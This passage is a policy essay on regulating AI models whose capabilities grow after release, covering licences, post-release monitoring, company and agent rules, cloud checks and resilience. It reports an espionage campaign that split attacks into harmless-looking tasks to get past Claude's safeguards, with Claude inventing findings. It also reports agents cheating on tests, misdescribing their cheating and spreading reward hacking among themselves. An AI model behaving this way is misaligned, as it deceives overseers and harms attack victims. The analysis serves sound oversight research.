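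The way federal approval seems to work now is also a good argument for a formal licence. If companies already wait for officials' informal consent, a law could at least specify the standard, set a deadline for the decision and let a company appeal. Jacobs's office promises "due process" as well as strong oversight. A formal approval would also record which version officials had tested and under what conditions, so somebody could later check whether the approval was out of date.

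### Delay, cost and approvals that go stale

Delay is the most immediate objection. If a developer has a new model ready every four months and approval adds six weeks, its best model would spend about a third of each cycle waiting. The added delay could be shorter, because developers already spend weeks on testing and some of the approval work could happen during that time. A delay can also give defenders a head start, as with Mythos Preview.

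Licensing is harder to justify for small updates. If every snapshot had needed a licence, OpenAI could presumably still have restored the earlier GPT-4o after the sycophantic update, but a newly trained correction would have had to wait for approval. A developer that worked like Cursor, with a new version about every five hours, would need nearly five approvals a day. A workable licence therefore has to cover a range of versions, and somebody has to decide how much a model can change before it falls outside that range.

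Good tests are also scarce. The *Washington Examiner* article on verification organisations, an opinion piece supporting the June draft, argues for licensing private verifiers partly because the necessary tests do not exist yet. The shortage is a reason to let several organisations develop tests, but it is also a reason not to make a model's release depend on passing them, because an unreliable test would block some safe models and let through some dangerous ones.

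Opponents also expect licensing to protect the companies that are already ahead. If one approval cost $20 million, it would take up 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 2% of a $1 billion budget. A large developer can also spread its legal and testing staff over many models. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Its support does not make the proposal wrong, but licensing would burden a company with an established testing department less than it would burden a newcomer.

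*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller developers most of the paperwork. This would work for many of them. But a cheaper model below the threshold may become dangerous with a better scaffold, and the exemption that protects competition would leave it without regular checks.

CSIS describes a broader federal concern that heavy regulation will discourage AI development. The resulting harm would be difficult to estimate, because nobody can observe the products that companies would have built. An estimate would also have to include lost safety benefits, such as finding software flaws that defenders would have caught with a model they were not yet allowed to use.

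The opposite objection is that a licence may do too little, because approvals go stale. A company can keep advertising an approval based on a score of 39 after the same weights score 47. Customers might take the approval as proof that the model is still safe and do less checking themselves. Governor Newsom had a similar worry, that SB 1047 would create a false sense of security. Under a law without approvals, the government at least does not endorse an outdated test.

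### Renewable and conditional licences

A licence could expire after six months unless the developer showed, with current scaffolds and token budgets, that the model still had an adequate margin. If new scaffolds appear at random times, the next renewal would come three months later on average, and six at most. With yearly renewals, the average would be six months.

Renewals would take up testers' time, although they would not delay new releases directly, because a model could stay on sale during the review. Five companies with four models each would need 40 renewals a year. At 20 business days each, these would take 800 days of testing, enough to keep about four teams busy before they tested any new models. Regulators could save work by testing only the most capable version of each model thoroughly, if the others really were weaker.

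The law would also have to specify what happens if a review is late. If the licence lapses, a backlog at the testing centre could cut off hospitals and other customers that depend on the model. If the licence continues automatically, the regulator has an incentive to put off difficult cases. As a compromise, existing customers could keep ordinary access while the developer switched off fine-tuning and limited token budgets for risky work.

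Licence conditions can cover changes between renewals. For example, a regulator could approve Tern for general use up to 50 million tokens per task, and require a new test before the developer raised that limit or added a tool for finding software flaws. The licence could also require the developer to retest within 20 business days of learning of a public scaffold, built by outsiders, that raised the score by 5 points or more. The scaffold in the example adds 8 points, so it would trigger a retest.

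The regulator could then restrict a few uses instead of withdrawing the whole model. That makes action more likely, because an official who can only approve or ban a widely used product will hesitate to ban it. Conditional approval could also shorten the initial delay, since a developer might release a model to vetted security teams first and get permission for wider access as the evidence improved.

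These changes would answer much of the objection about stale approvals and some of the objection about delay. They would probably entrench incumbents further, because developers would bear the cost again at every renewal, and spending thresholds would help only by exempting some models. A condition about public scaffolds would work only if someone looked for them, and a criminal group would have no reason to publish its own.

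## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

A licence condition about public scaffolds works only if somebody notices when a new scaffold appears. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models after release, and developers have their own reasons to look for customers who misuse their products. But much of the data they collect is about how people use a model or what harm they do with it, and neither reliably shows what the model can now do.

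### From a signal to a decision

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers monitor agent benchmark leaderboards, GitHub, new research papers and social media. Developers can also check their own usage logs, outside evaluations and AI incident databases.

If staff see that a new agent built on their released model has beaten the previous best score on a hacking leaderboard by 12 points, they first have to find out whether the score is genuine. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions. The new agent might therefore have scored higher only because it is better at finding answers.

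If the score holds up, staff run the agent on the company's own tests and compare the result with the danger threshold, including the safety margin. They may then do nothing, order a full re-test, block certain requests, limit risky uses to vetted customers or, in the worst case, withdraw the model.

These steps take time. For the hypothetical model Tern, closer monitoring could have saved at most the ten days before staff found the scaffold, and none of the roughly four weeks of testing that followed.

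Some organisations have no plan for the later steps. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's testing centre CAISI, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do about an anomaly after finding it. Deciding in advance which test score requires action, as Tern's developer did in its report to the EU, removes some of that uncertainty.

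### Capability, use and harm

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Measuring capabilities falls under functionality, which mainly covers whether a system still works as intended. A coding agent that has become much better at breaking into computers could pass that check because it still writes good code.

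For a rule about capability gains, it is more useful to ask what each source of information reveals about capability, use and harm.

| Source | What the model can do | How people use it | What harm results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-tests and outside evaluations | Measured directly, up to the testers' skill and budget | Nothing | Nothing |
| Leaderboards, code repositories, papers | Early signs of new methods | Some hints | Nothing |
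| Usage logs | Only what users have tried | Measured directly, where the developer has the logs | Little, because damage happens elsewhere |
| Misuse reports | A lower bound | Cases that somebody detected | Some |
| Incident databases | A weak lower bound | Some | Harm that somebody reported |

A lack of incidents is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Perhaps nobody has tried to use it, or an attack succeeded and the victim never learned that AI was involved. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts to misuse a model, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that somebody notices a success and traces it to the model. If the attempts are independent, the probability that no successful attack appears in the records is

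(1 − *s* · *d*)^*N*.

Suppose attackers make 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, and monitoring has a 30% chance of detecting each success. The chance that monitoring detects no successful attack is about 54%, although the chance that at least one succeeded is about 88%. If nobody has tried yet, the records stay empty however capable the model is.

A serious incident also does not prove that a model has gained an ability, because a skilled criminal may have done the hard parts.

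Collections of incidents are also hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from GitHub and online forums. A language model sorted them and rated 121 as severe. According to the site, these are reports, not verified events. They also can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents did without trouble. If complaints double, the agents may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using them.

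Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each AI incident database uses its own criteria, which makes their totals hard to compare. One workshop participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. An attack that a company keeps quiet about is therefore likely to be missing from these databases.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

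The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

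The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days, it investigated how far the operation extended, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. It did not report withdrawing a model or restricting other customers.

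MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, has added the campaign to its public records so that security teams elsewhere can learn from it. Anthropic did not say when the campaign started. MITRE dates it to September 2025, which would mean it ran for a couple of weeks at most before Anthropic noticed, but MITRE may have used the month of detection.

Release testing seems to have only partly covered this use. Anthropic's policy at the time called for investigating hacking ability. That can show whether a model is good at hacking, but not whether safeguards will recognise an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. The group also used its own scaffold, which connected mostly free security tools and kept track of the attack across many sessions.

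Anthropic wrote that it had expected these abilities to develop but that the speed and scale stood out. It did not compare the campaign with its release tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group got more out of Claude than the testers had or used abilities the testers already knew about. The first would mean that the model's capability score was too low, and the second that the score may have been right but the safeguards were weak.

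The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the same method among every class of hacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and noted that anyone can now download agent frameworks that reproduce much of the scaffold. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like.

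In one case, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks. An API key is the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate business. Checking customers' identities therefore offers little protection.

Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case in which somebody illicitly used a model's output to train another model. The models' safeguards may explain this, but people had also had little opportunity for misuse. By the end of August, Fable had been on general sale for less than three months, and few people had access to Mythos.

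### How much misuse goes unnoticed

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified. Nobody can work out from this number how many accounts the company missed. If the number doubled next year, the cause could be more misuse or better detection.

There seems to be no public study of what share of real misuse developers catch, or how long they usually take. The closest evidence comes from tests in which AI agents cheat, because researchers know the rules and can read the full record of each run. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs. He audited every run individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not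 all count the same thing, so the gap does not measure how much cheating the earlier ones missed, but it suggests that the amount found depends heavily on how closely auditors examine the runs.

AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its own hacking tests, then estimated how many cases this monitor missed by checking it against examples that people had found. AISI treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, likewise describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model.

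Asking models about their own behaviour does not help much in detecting cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI questioned the five models after testing them, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in ordinary computer tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one, without needing a judge. A developer could try something similar on its live service by paying testers to pose as attackers, then counting how many it caught and how many days that took. This would measure the detection rate *d* for at least some kinds of misuse.

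*Documented AI Agent Incidents* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about monitoring. In the cases it collects, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had used it. However, a collection of known incidents will tend to leave out cases in which an agent successfully hid the evidence.

Attackers are harder to detect in real traffic than in a test because they make up a much smaller share of users. Suppose that 10 of a service's million accounts belong to serious attackers, and that a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts will belong to an attacker. Raising the threshold for flagging an account would give investigators fewer innocent customers to check, but the classifier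 would miss more attackers, especially those who split their work into ordinary-looking tasks.

### Gray Swan's comparison of agents

Outside testers can examine a released model without seeing anyone's conversations. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, which includes 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures, among other things, how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

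| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Most public safety data come from developers, who choose their own tests. With Gray Swan's tests, a regulator can compare 20 models on the same scenarios, and could reasonably ask Google why one of its models cheated in most runs. Small differences between models are much weaker evidence, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the best Gemini 4 result.

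The cheating rate measures the model's tendency to cheat, so it could stay the same while the model became much better at hacking. The rate also depends on the set-up. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a company that writes careful instructions may see less cheating than Gray Swan did.

Teams of agents may behave differently from a single agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Something similar may have happened in July, during the test in which OpenAI's agents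 attacked Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring software.

A model that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but they cheated more than their main rivals.

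Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are realistic. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Gray Swan tests each new release. To detect later gains, somebody would also have to retest the same model with newer scaffolds and larger token budgets. The tracker could be a good place to publish such results, because it already has a separate report for each of 78 models.

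### What a developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, suspend accounts and change safeguards for everyone at once, but it sees only part of what users are doing. In the espionage case, the attackers' own software held the overall plan and Claude received it in pieces. Anthropic also noted that it could see only how Claude was used, so it would not have known if the group had given other tasks to another company's model.

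When customers reach the model through another cloud company, the logs may be on that company's machines. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses deploying them monitor this and share what they learn. Even a willing business may be unable to share its logs because they contain personal data or it has promised its customers confidentiality. The cloud company may notice an unusual amount of computing without knowing what it is for, and the business may know its customers but have nobody who can recognise a new hacking technique.

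With open weights run privately, neither the developer nor a cloud company has any logs.

| How people run the model | Who can log requests | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | The developer | Ban accounts, change safeguards, withdraw the model |
| Through another cloud company | The cloud company or the business using the model, depending on the service | Ask the other company to act, or enforce its contract |
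| Privately, from open weights | Only the person running it | Almost nothing, apart from warning others |

Outsiders can monitor an open-weight model's capabilities more easily than its misuse. Once published, the model stays available for re-testing, whereas a hosted model may become unavailable when its developer retires it. If someone publishes a better scaffold for an open-weight model, outsiders can measure the gain within days, but nobody can find out how many criminals are using the scaffold.

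Watermarks and agent identifiers could make some activity easier to trace. But Rao and colleagues cite warnings that hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text, and a person running an agent privately has little reason to attach an identifier.

### The privacy objection

Under close monitoring, a company's software and sometimes its staff examine what people type. Customers discuss their health, legal problems and business secrets with AI systems, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. In the example with a million accounts, investigators would have to look into about 1,000 innocent people to catch 9 attackers. Removing names does not always hide a user's identity, because the times and details in an incident report can still reveal it.

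Anthropic's tool Clio studies conversations in aggregate. It groups similar conversations and describes each group, so analysts can see general patterns without reading individual chats. Its developers acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Aggregation works well for noticing that many more people are asking about a certain kind of software flaw. It is much less suited to finding a single espionage team, because a summary that protects the privacy of small groups of users also hides small groups of attackers.

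Goemans and colleagues describe a more targeted method, in which software checks requests automatically and keeps a log for inspection only when a very precise classifier finds signs of particular kinds of misuse, such as developing a pathogen. Most customers' conversations would then not be logged for investigators. But the method can find only the kinds of misuse that the classifier's designers anticipated. A classifier held to a high standard of precision also flags fewer ambiguous cases, and the tasks in the espionage campaign were designed to be ambiguous.

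Customers with highly confidential work might accept monitoring only through confidential computing, which processes data on special hardware so that the cloud company can't read it. Goemans and colleagues think this would need further technical advances, and doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally or commercially workable.

Re-testing a model and searching public code for new scaffolds avoid all these difficulties, since neither requires customer data. A regulator that mainly wants to know whether a released model has become more capable can therefore require both without asking companies to read more of their users' conversations.

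## Rules aimed at systems, companies, agents and cloud providers

A search of public code cannot find a scaffold that its builder keeps private. Rules could instead apply to companies that build scaffolds, large AI developers as organisations, agents, or the cloud companies that supply computing power. Goemans and colleagues discuss all four as additions to model-level rules, along with measures to help society withstand misuse.

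To compare these rules, suppose that a twelve-person security company called Petrel, not a university, built the scaffold that raised Tern's hacking score from 39 to 47. Petrel trains no models and uses Tern through its developer's API. It spends $4 million a year on research, sells a tool that finds flaws in its customers' software, and keeps the scaffold secret. Under most model-level rules, Petrel has no duties, and Tern's developer may never learn about the gain.

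Some real security companies say that a system like Petrel's matters more than the model inside it. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Fort's company, AISLE, sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that the small models were given the relevant code, a description of the flaw and hints, so they didn't have to do much of the search. AISLE also ran its system on FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had already scanned with Mythos, and found three more flaws. This shows that Anthropic's scan missed something, but not how much AISLE's scaffold added to its model.

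### Duties for companies that build systems

Goemans and colleagues would not ask most companies that build on a model, such as the maker of a language-learning app, to follow frontier safety practices. They argue that when a system is much more capable than its base model, its builder is best placed to take at least some responsibility. The builder could test the whole system and add safeguards, as model developers do now. They consider this most important for systems designed for coding, machine-learning research or cybersecurity.

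A law might apply to any company whose scaffold raises a model's score on a standard hacking test by at least 5 points. Petrel's scaffold adds 8, so Petrel would have to assess the tool, vet its customers and perhaps block some uses. This approach suits systems gain, and also inference gain if the builder sets the token budget. It would miss criminals who build their own scaffolds.

Regulators would also have difficulty finding Petrel among thousands of ordinary applications. Suppose there are 10,000 products built on large models and 10 of them pass the 5-point line. If a basic hacking test costs $3,600, roughly the price of five attempts at each of AISI's shorter tasks, testing every product would cost $36 million, or $3.6 million for each system found. Testing only the 500 products sold for security, coding or AI research would cost $1.8 million, but would miss a general office agent that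 happened to be good at hacking.

Regulators could make companies test their own products, but a company that expects extra duties if the gain exceeds 5 points has a reason not to measure it. For Petrel, the staff and legal advice would probably cost more than the tests. At $100,000 a year, the staff and legal advice would equal 2.5% of its research budget.

Model developers could make the job easier by following a suggestion from Goemans and colleagues to publish detailed model cards and explain the limits of their tests. If Tern's card described the scaffold used to get the score of 39, Petrel could see that its own result was well outside what the developer had tested.

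Builders of AI systems already have duties under product liability, negligence, data protection and consumer protection law. The EU's AI Act also regulates some systems according to their purpose. But by late 2026 no major jurisdiction appears to have given a company new duties simply because its scaffold makes a model more capable.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

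Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor proxy for danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. They also list questions that a compute rule has to answer, such as whether to count a training run that fails and restarts, and whether to cover a new model built to a more efficient design that a regulated model invented. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators can follow it more easily.

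A law could apply to models with dangerous properties instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. They also reject rules on uses as the main way to control frontier risks, because users can rarely detect deception or other problems that arise in training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. They think HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required a small business to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

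One argument for regulating AI developers as institutions is that they resemble banks, which the United States largely regulates this way. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory usually does not become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their products and run them continuously. Some of their risks also don't come from any one model, such as the risk that a developer might fail to protect a secret training method or to notice an employee sabotaging its security.

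The proposal's disclosure rules are its most useful part for dealing with capability gains after release. A developer would regularly report whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially. These rules would apply whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new system, so the boundaries between models would have no legal significance.

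This would remove California's problem of deciding when a model is "substantially modified", so a company could no longer avoid a report by arguing that a new scaffold had left the model unchanged. Someone would still have to judge whether a gain was "substantial", and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities would remain difficult.

The rule would work well if Tern's own developer had built the scaffold, even for internal use. But Petrel spends only $4 million, far below the $1 billion threshold, so it would not have to report anything. Tern's developer would have to report capabilities it had discovered, but it can't report a scaffold it doesn't know about.

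Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The second is that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They say regulating the leading developers would still be necessary but might not be enough, and admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

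Open-weight models widen that gap. Petrel could download one from a large developer and improve it, and regulators would learn nothing about the result from the developer's required reports. Goemans and colleagues add that entry requirements for companies, like licences for models, can favour incumbents, and that a company's internal governance can become box-ticking. For example, a large developer could appoint a risk committee and file every report on time without ever trying a better scaffold.

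The laws of California, New York and Illinois already follow this approach in part, because they combine a training-compute threshold with extra duties for large developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. Lawfare describes another version under consideration in the US executive branch, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. A government agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body, or that the body would stifle companies with rules.

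### Identifying agents and limiting their authority

Another approach regulates what an agent may do and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems and shared protocols that would operate outside the agents. It compares this to traffic safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training.

An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. It could link the agent to the person or company responsible for it, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the responsible party's name private and reveal it only when, for example, a court needs it. The ID could also connect an agent to any helpers it creates, which would make it easier to notice a harmful task that somebody has split into innocent-looking pieces.

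An ID could also carry certificates stating which tools an agent can use, how far it may act without human approval, or how capable it is after modifications to the model. The last would be the most useful for Petrel's scaffold, but Chan and colleagues expect that certifying it would require analysing the agent's past behaviour, and nobody has worked out how to do that while protecting privacy. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that websites certified by the company TRUSTe for their privacy practices were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

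Limits on an agent's authority are more practical. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer", which monitors an agent and lets a person or a trusted program reject an action. Petrel's tool could be allowed to search a customer's code by itself but need approval before testing an attack on a machine outside the customer's network. This limit would apply whether Tern scored 39 or 47, so nobody would have to detect the gain first. It would not stop a customer who wanted to attack the machine, because the customer could approve the action.

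IDs would do little when Petrel's tool is finding flaws, because it can study a copy of a program on Petrel's own computers, where no outside service would ask for identification. A website could demand an ID if the agent later probed its servers, but a criminal's agent could pretend to be human, and the tests websites use to tell people from software are unreliable.

ID systems could harm honest users. They record who uses which agents, so a leak could help attackers pick valuable targets. People who need anonymity, such as whistleblowers, could lose some of it. IDs are also useful only once many services recognise them, whereas an oversight layer can help the first company that installs it.

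Governments have begun to act on identification, but not on capability:

- In the EU, people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system under a duty that took effect on 2 August 2026, as Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world’s first AI law*, reports. Chan and colleagues had suggested that IDs could become part of this disclosure, but the duty itself does not require them.
- Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register an "agent code" for software acting on their behalf, according to Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) explains that the government had narrowed the plan to one agent per person, with companies left out at first. Experts warned that it could create security risks and still fail to achieve its aims.
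- China issued its first national standard for connecting AI agents in June, which includes "digital ID cards", as reported by Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*.

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner was preparing a bill on agents in June, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026). Estonia's first phase would not cover Petrel because it is a company. None of these measures would require Petrel to report that its scaffold had raised Tern's score.

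### Testing several agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do as a group. Models that each pass their safety tests can still cause harm together, for instance when each carries out a different step of a cyberattack. Agents may also help one another get around safeguards that none could overcome alone. The paper therefore calls for tests of groups of agents, including groups with a malicious member.

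This could matter for Petrel if its scaffold combined Tern with a rival's model that was better at writing attacks. Tern's developer could test copies of Tern together, but it would need the rival's cooperation to test the combination properly. Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy may hinder this, and suggest that governments help developers coordinate.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before testers vary the scaffold or the number of copies. Testers would have to choose the combinations that seem most dangerous, but researchers are still working out how groups of agents would cause harm. Even if testers chose well, they would miss Petrel's scaffold unless they had a copy or built something similar.

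If a group causes harm, it may be unclear who should pay. Courts often ask whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues say that if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither would be liable. A law that made Petrel and its customers jointly liable would give both a reason to test the tool, but a twelve-person company could not pay for the damage from a large disaster.

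### Checks by cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers help enforce AI rules. Providers could verify customers' identities, record how much computing each customer uses, check some of what customers report and cut off those who break the law. A provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing the job has used. It can't tell which data the customer used or whether they ran a particular safety test without seeing their code and data.

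Goemans and colleagues think a large increase in inference compute might work as a warning sign for tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from very long runs, such as finding flaws in code. They doubt that harmful runs would always be large enough to stand out. At AISI's average price of about $10 per run, five attempts at each of 1,000 programs would cost $50,000, which is a small bill for a business customer of a large cloud company.

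They suggest combining signals. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 9 of 10 attackers, but also about 1,000 innocent customers. Suppose a second test for unusually heavy use flags half of the attackers and 2% of everyone else. If the two signals are independent, both would flag about 4.5 attackers and 20 innocent customers. Investigators would have far fewer accounts to check, and almost one in five would belong to an attacker, but they would miss more than half of the attackers.

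The signals would not be independent. Security companies like Petrel constantly ask about software flaws and use a lot of computing power, so they would trigger both tests more often than other honest customers. Goemans and colleagues would therefore exempt use that fits a verified customer's legitimate purpose. That is sensible, but exempting Petrel would also exempt any dishonest customer using its tool.

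In this case the cloud company might see only the developer's servers and not Petrel, because Petrel buys access to Tern from the developer. If Petrel ran an open-weight model on rented chips instead, the cloud company would see Petrel's account and how much computing it used, but not the scaffold. Heim and colleagues focus on workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so they would leave Petrel out either way.

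Customer checks raise legal problems too. Goemans and colleagues cite an objection that identity checks by cloud companies would conflict with privacy rules. Monitoring what customers do is even more intrusive, and contracts often forbid it. Customers could also move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues say their plan depends on international cooperation. Their main example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force.

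The United States does have a new cloud rule, with a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, and data centres that work together count as one. Those already providing this much have 90 days to get a licence.

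According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) had already made customer checks on remote access a condition of licences for certain chip exports to China. Both rules depend on who uses the chips, and neither requires anyone to check whether a model has become more capable. An American company like Petrel could make Tern twice as good at hacking without falling under either rule.

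### Preparing for gains that nobody detects

Societal resilience is a society's ability to cope with harmful events and recover from them. Its big advantage over the other approaches is that nobody has to know about Petrel's scaffold. If a hospital installs security updates within 5 days instead of 60, attackers have one twelfth as long to use a flaw after an update becomes available, whichever model or scaffold they used to find it.

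Software companies, hospitals, power grid operators and governments would do most of this work. Protection can also come from outside computing. Goemans and colleagues cite US policy that federally funded researchers should order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening could stop some biological attacks even if the attacker had combined a model with secret pathogen data, which is an asset gain that testers could hardly measure.

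Ball and Ramakrishnan think a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They expect the defences to include frontier models, which defenders can also use to find flaws. Petrel's scaffold could help if hospitals and software companies got to use it before criminals did.

Resilience is expensive because many organisations have to prepare for attacks that may never come. Some old equipment can't receive updates, and an update helps only after somebody has found and fixed the flaw. Relying on resilience also puts part of the burden of a dangerous product on people who never chose to use it. Hammond and colleagues point out that some institutions work only because people are limited in number and ability. For example, a public office that can handle 100 complaints a day may stop working if agents send it 100,000.

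### Petrel under each approach

| Approach | Who has the duty | Trigger | Gains it suits best | Result for Petrel's scaffold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System rules | Petrel | Scaffold adds a set amount of capability | Systems gain | Covered, if somebody finds Petrel | Screening thousands of products |
| Company rules | Tern's developer | Yearly spending | Any gain the developer makes or discovers | Missed while the scaffold is secret | Reports, audits and box-ticking |
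| Agent IDs and limits | Petrel, its customers and online services | Agent acts on somebody else's system | Systems gain | Some actions limited, but the gain stays hidden | Less privacy; IDs need wide adoption |
| Tests of several agents | Developers and public testers | New agent or combination | Systems gain from teams | Found only if testers have a similar scaffold | Very many combinations |
| Cloud rules | Cloud company | New customer or unusual use | Inference gain | Probably missed | Privacy, legal conflicts and staff |
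| Resilience | Software companies, infrastructure operators, governments | None | Any gain, including asset gain | Less damage, without detection | Preparing for attacks that may not come |

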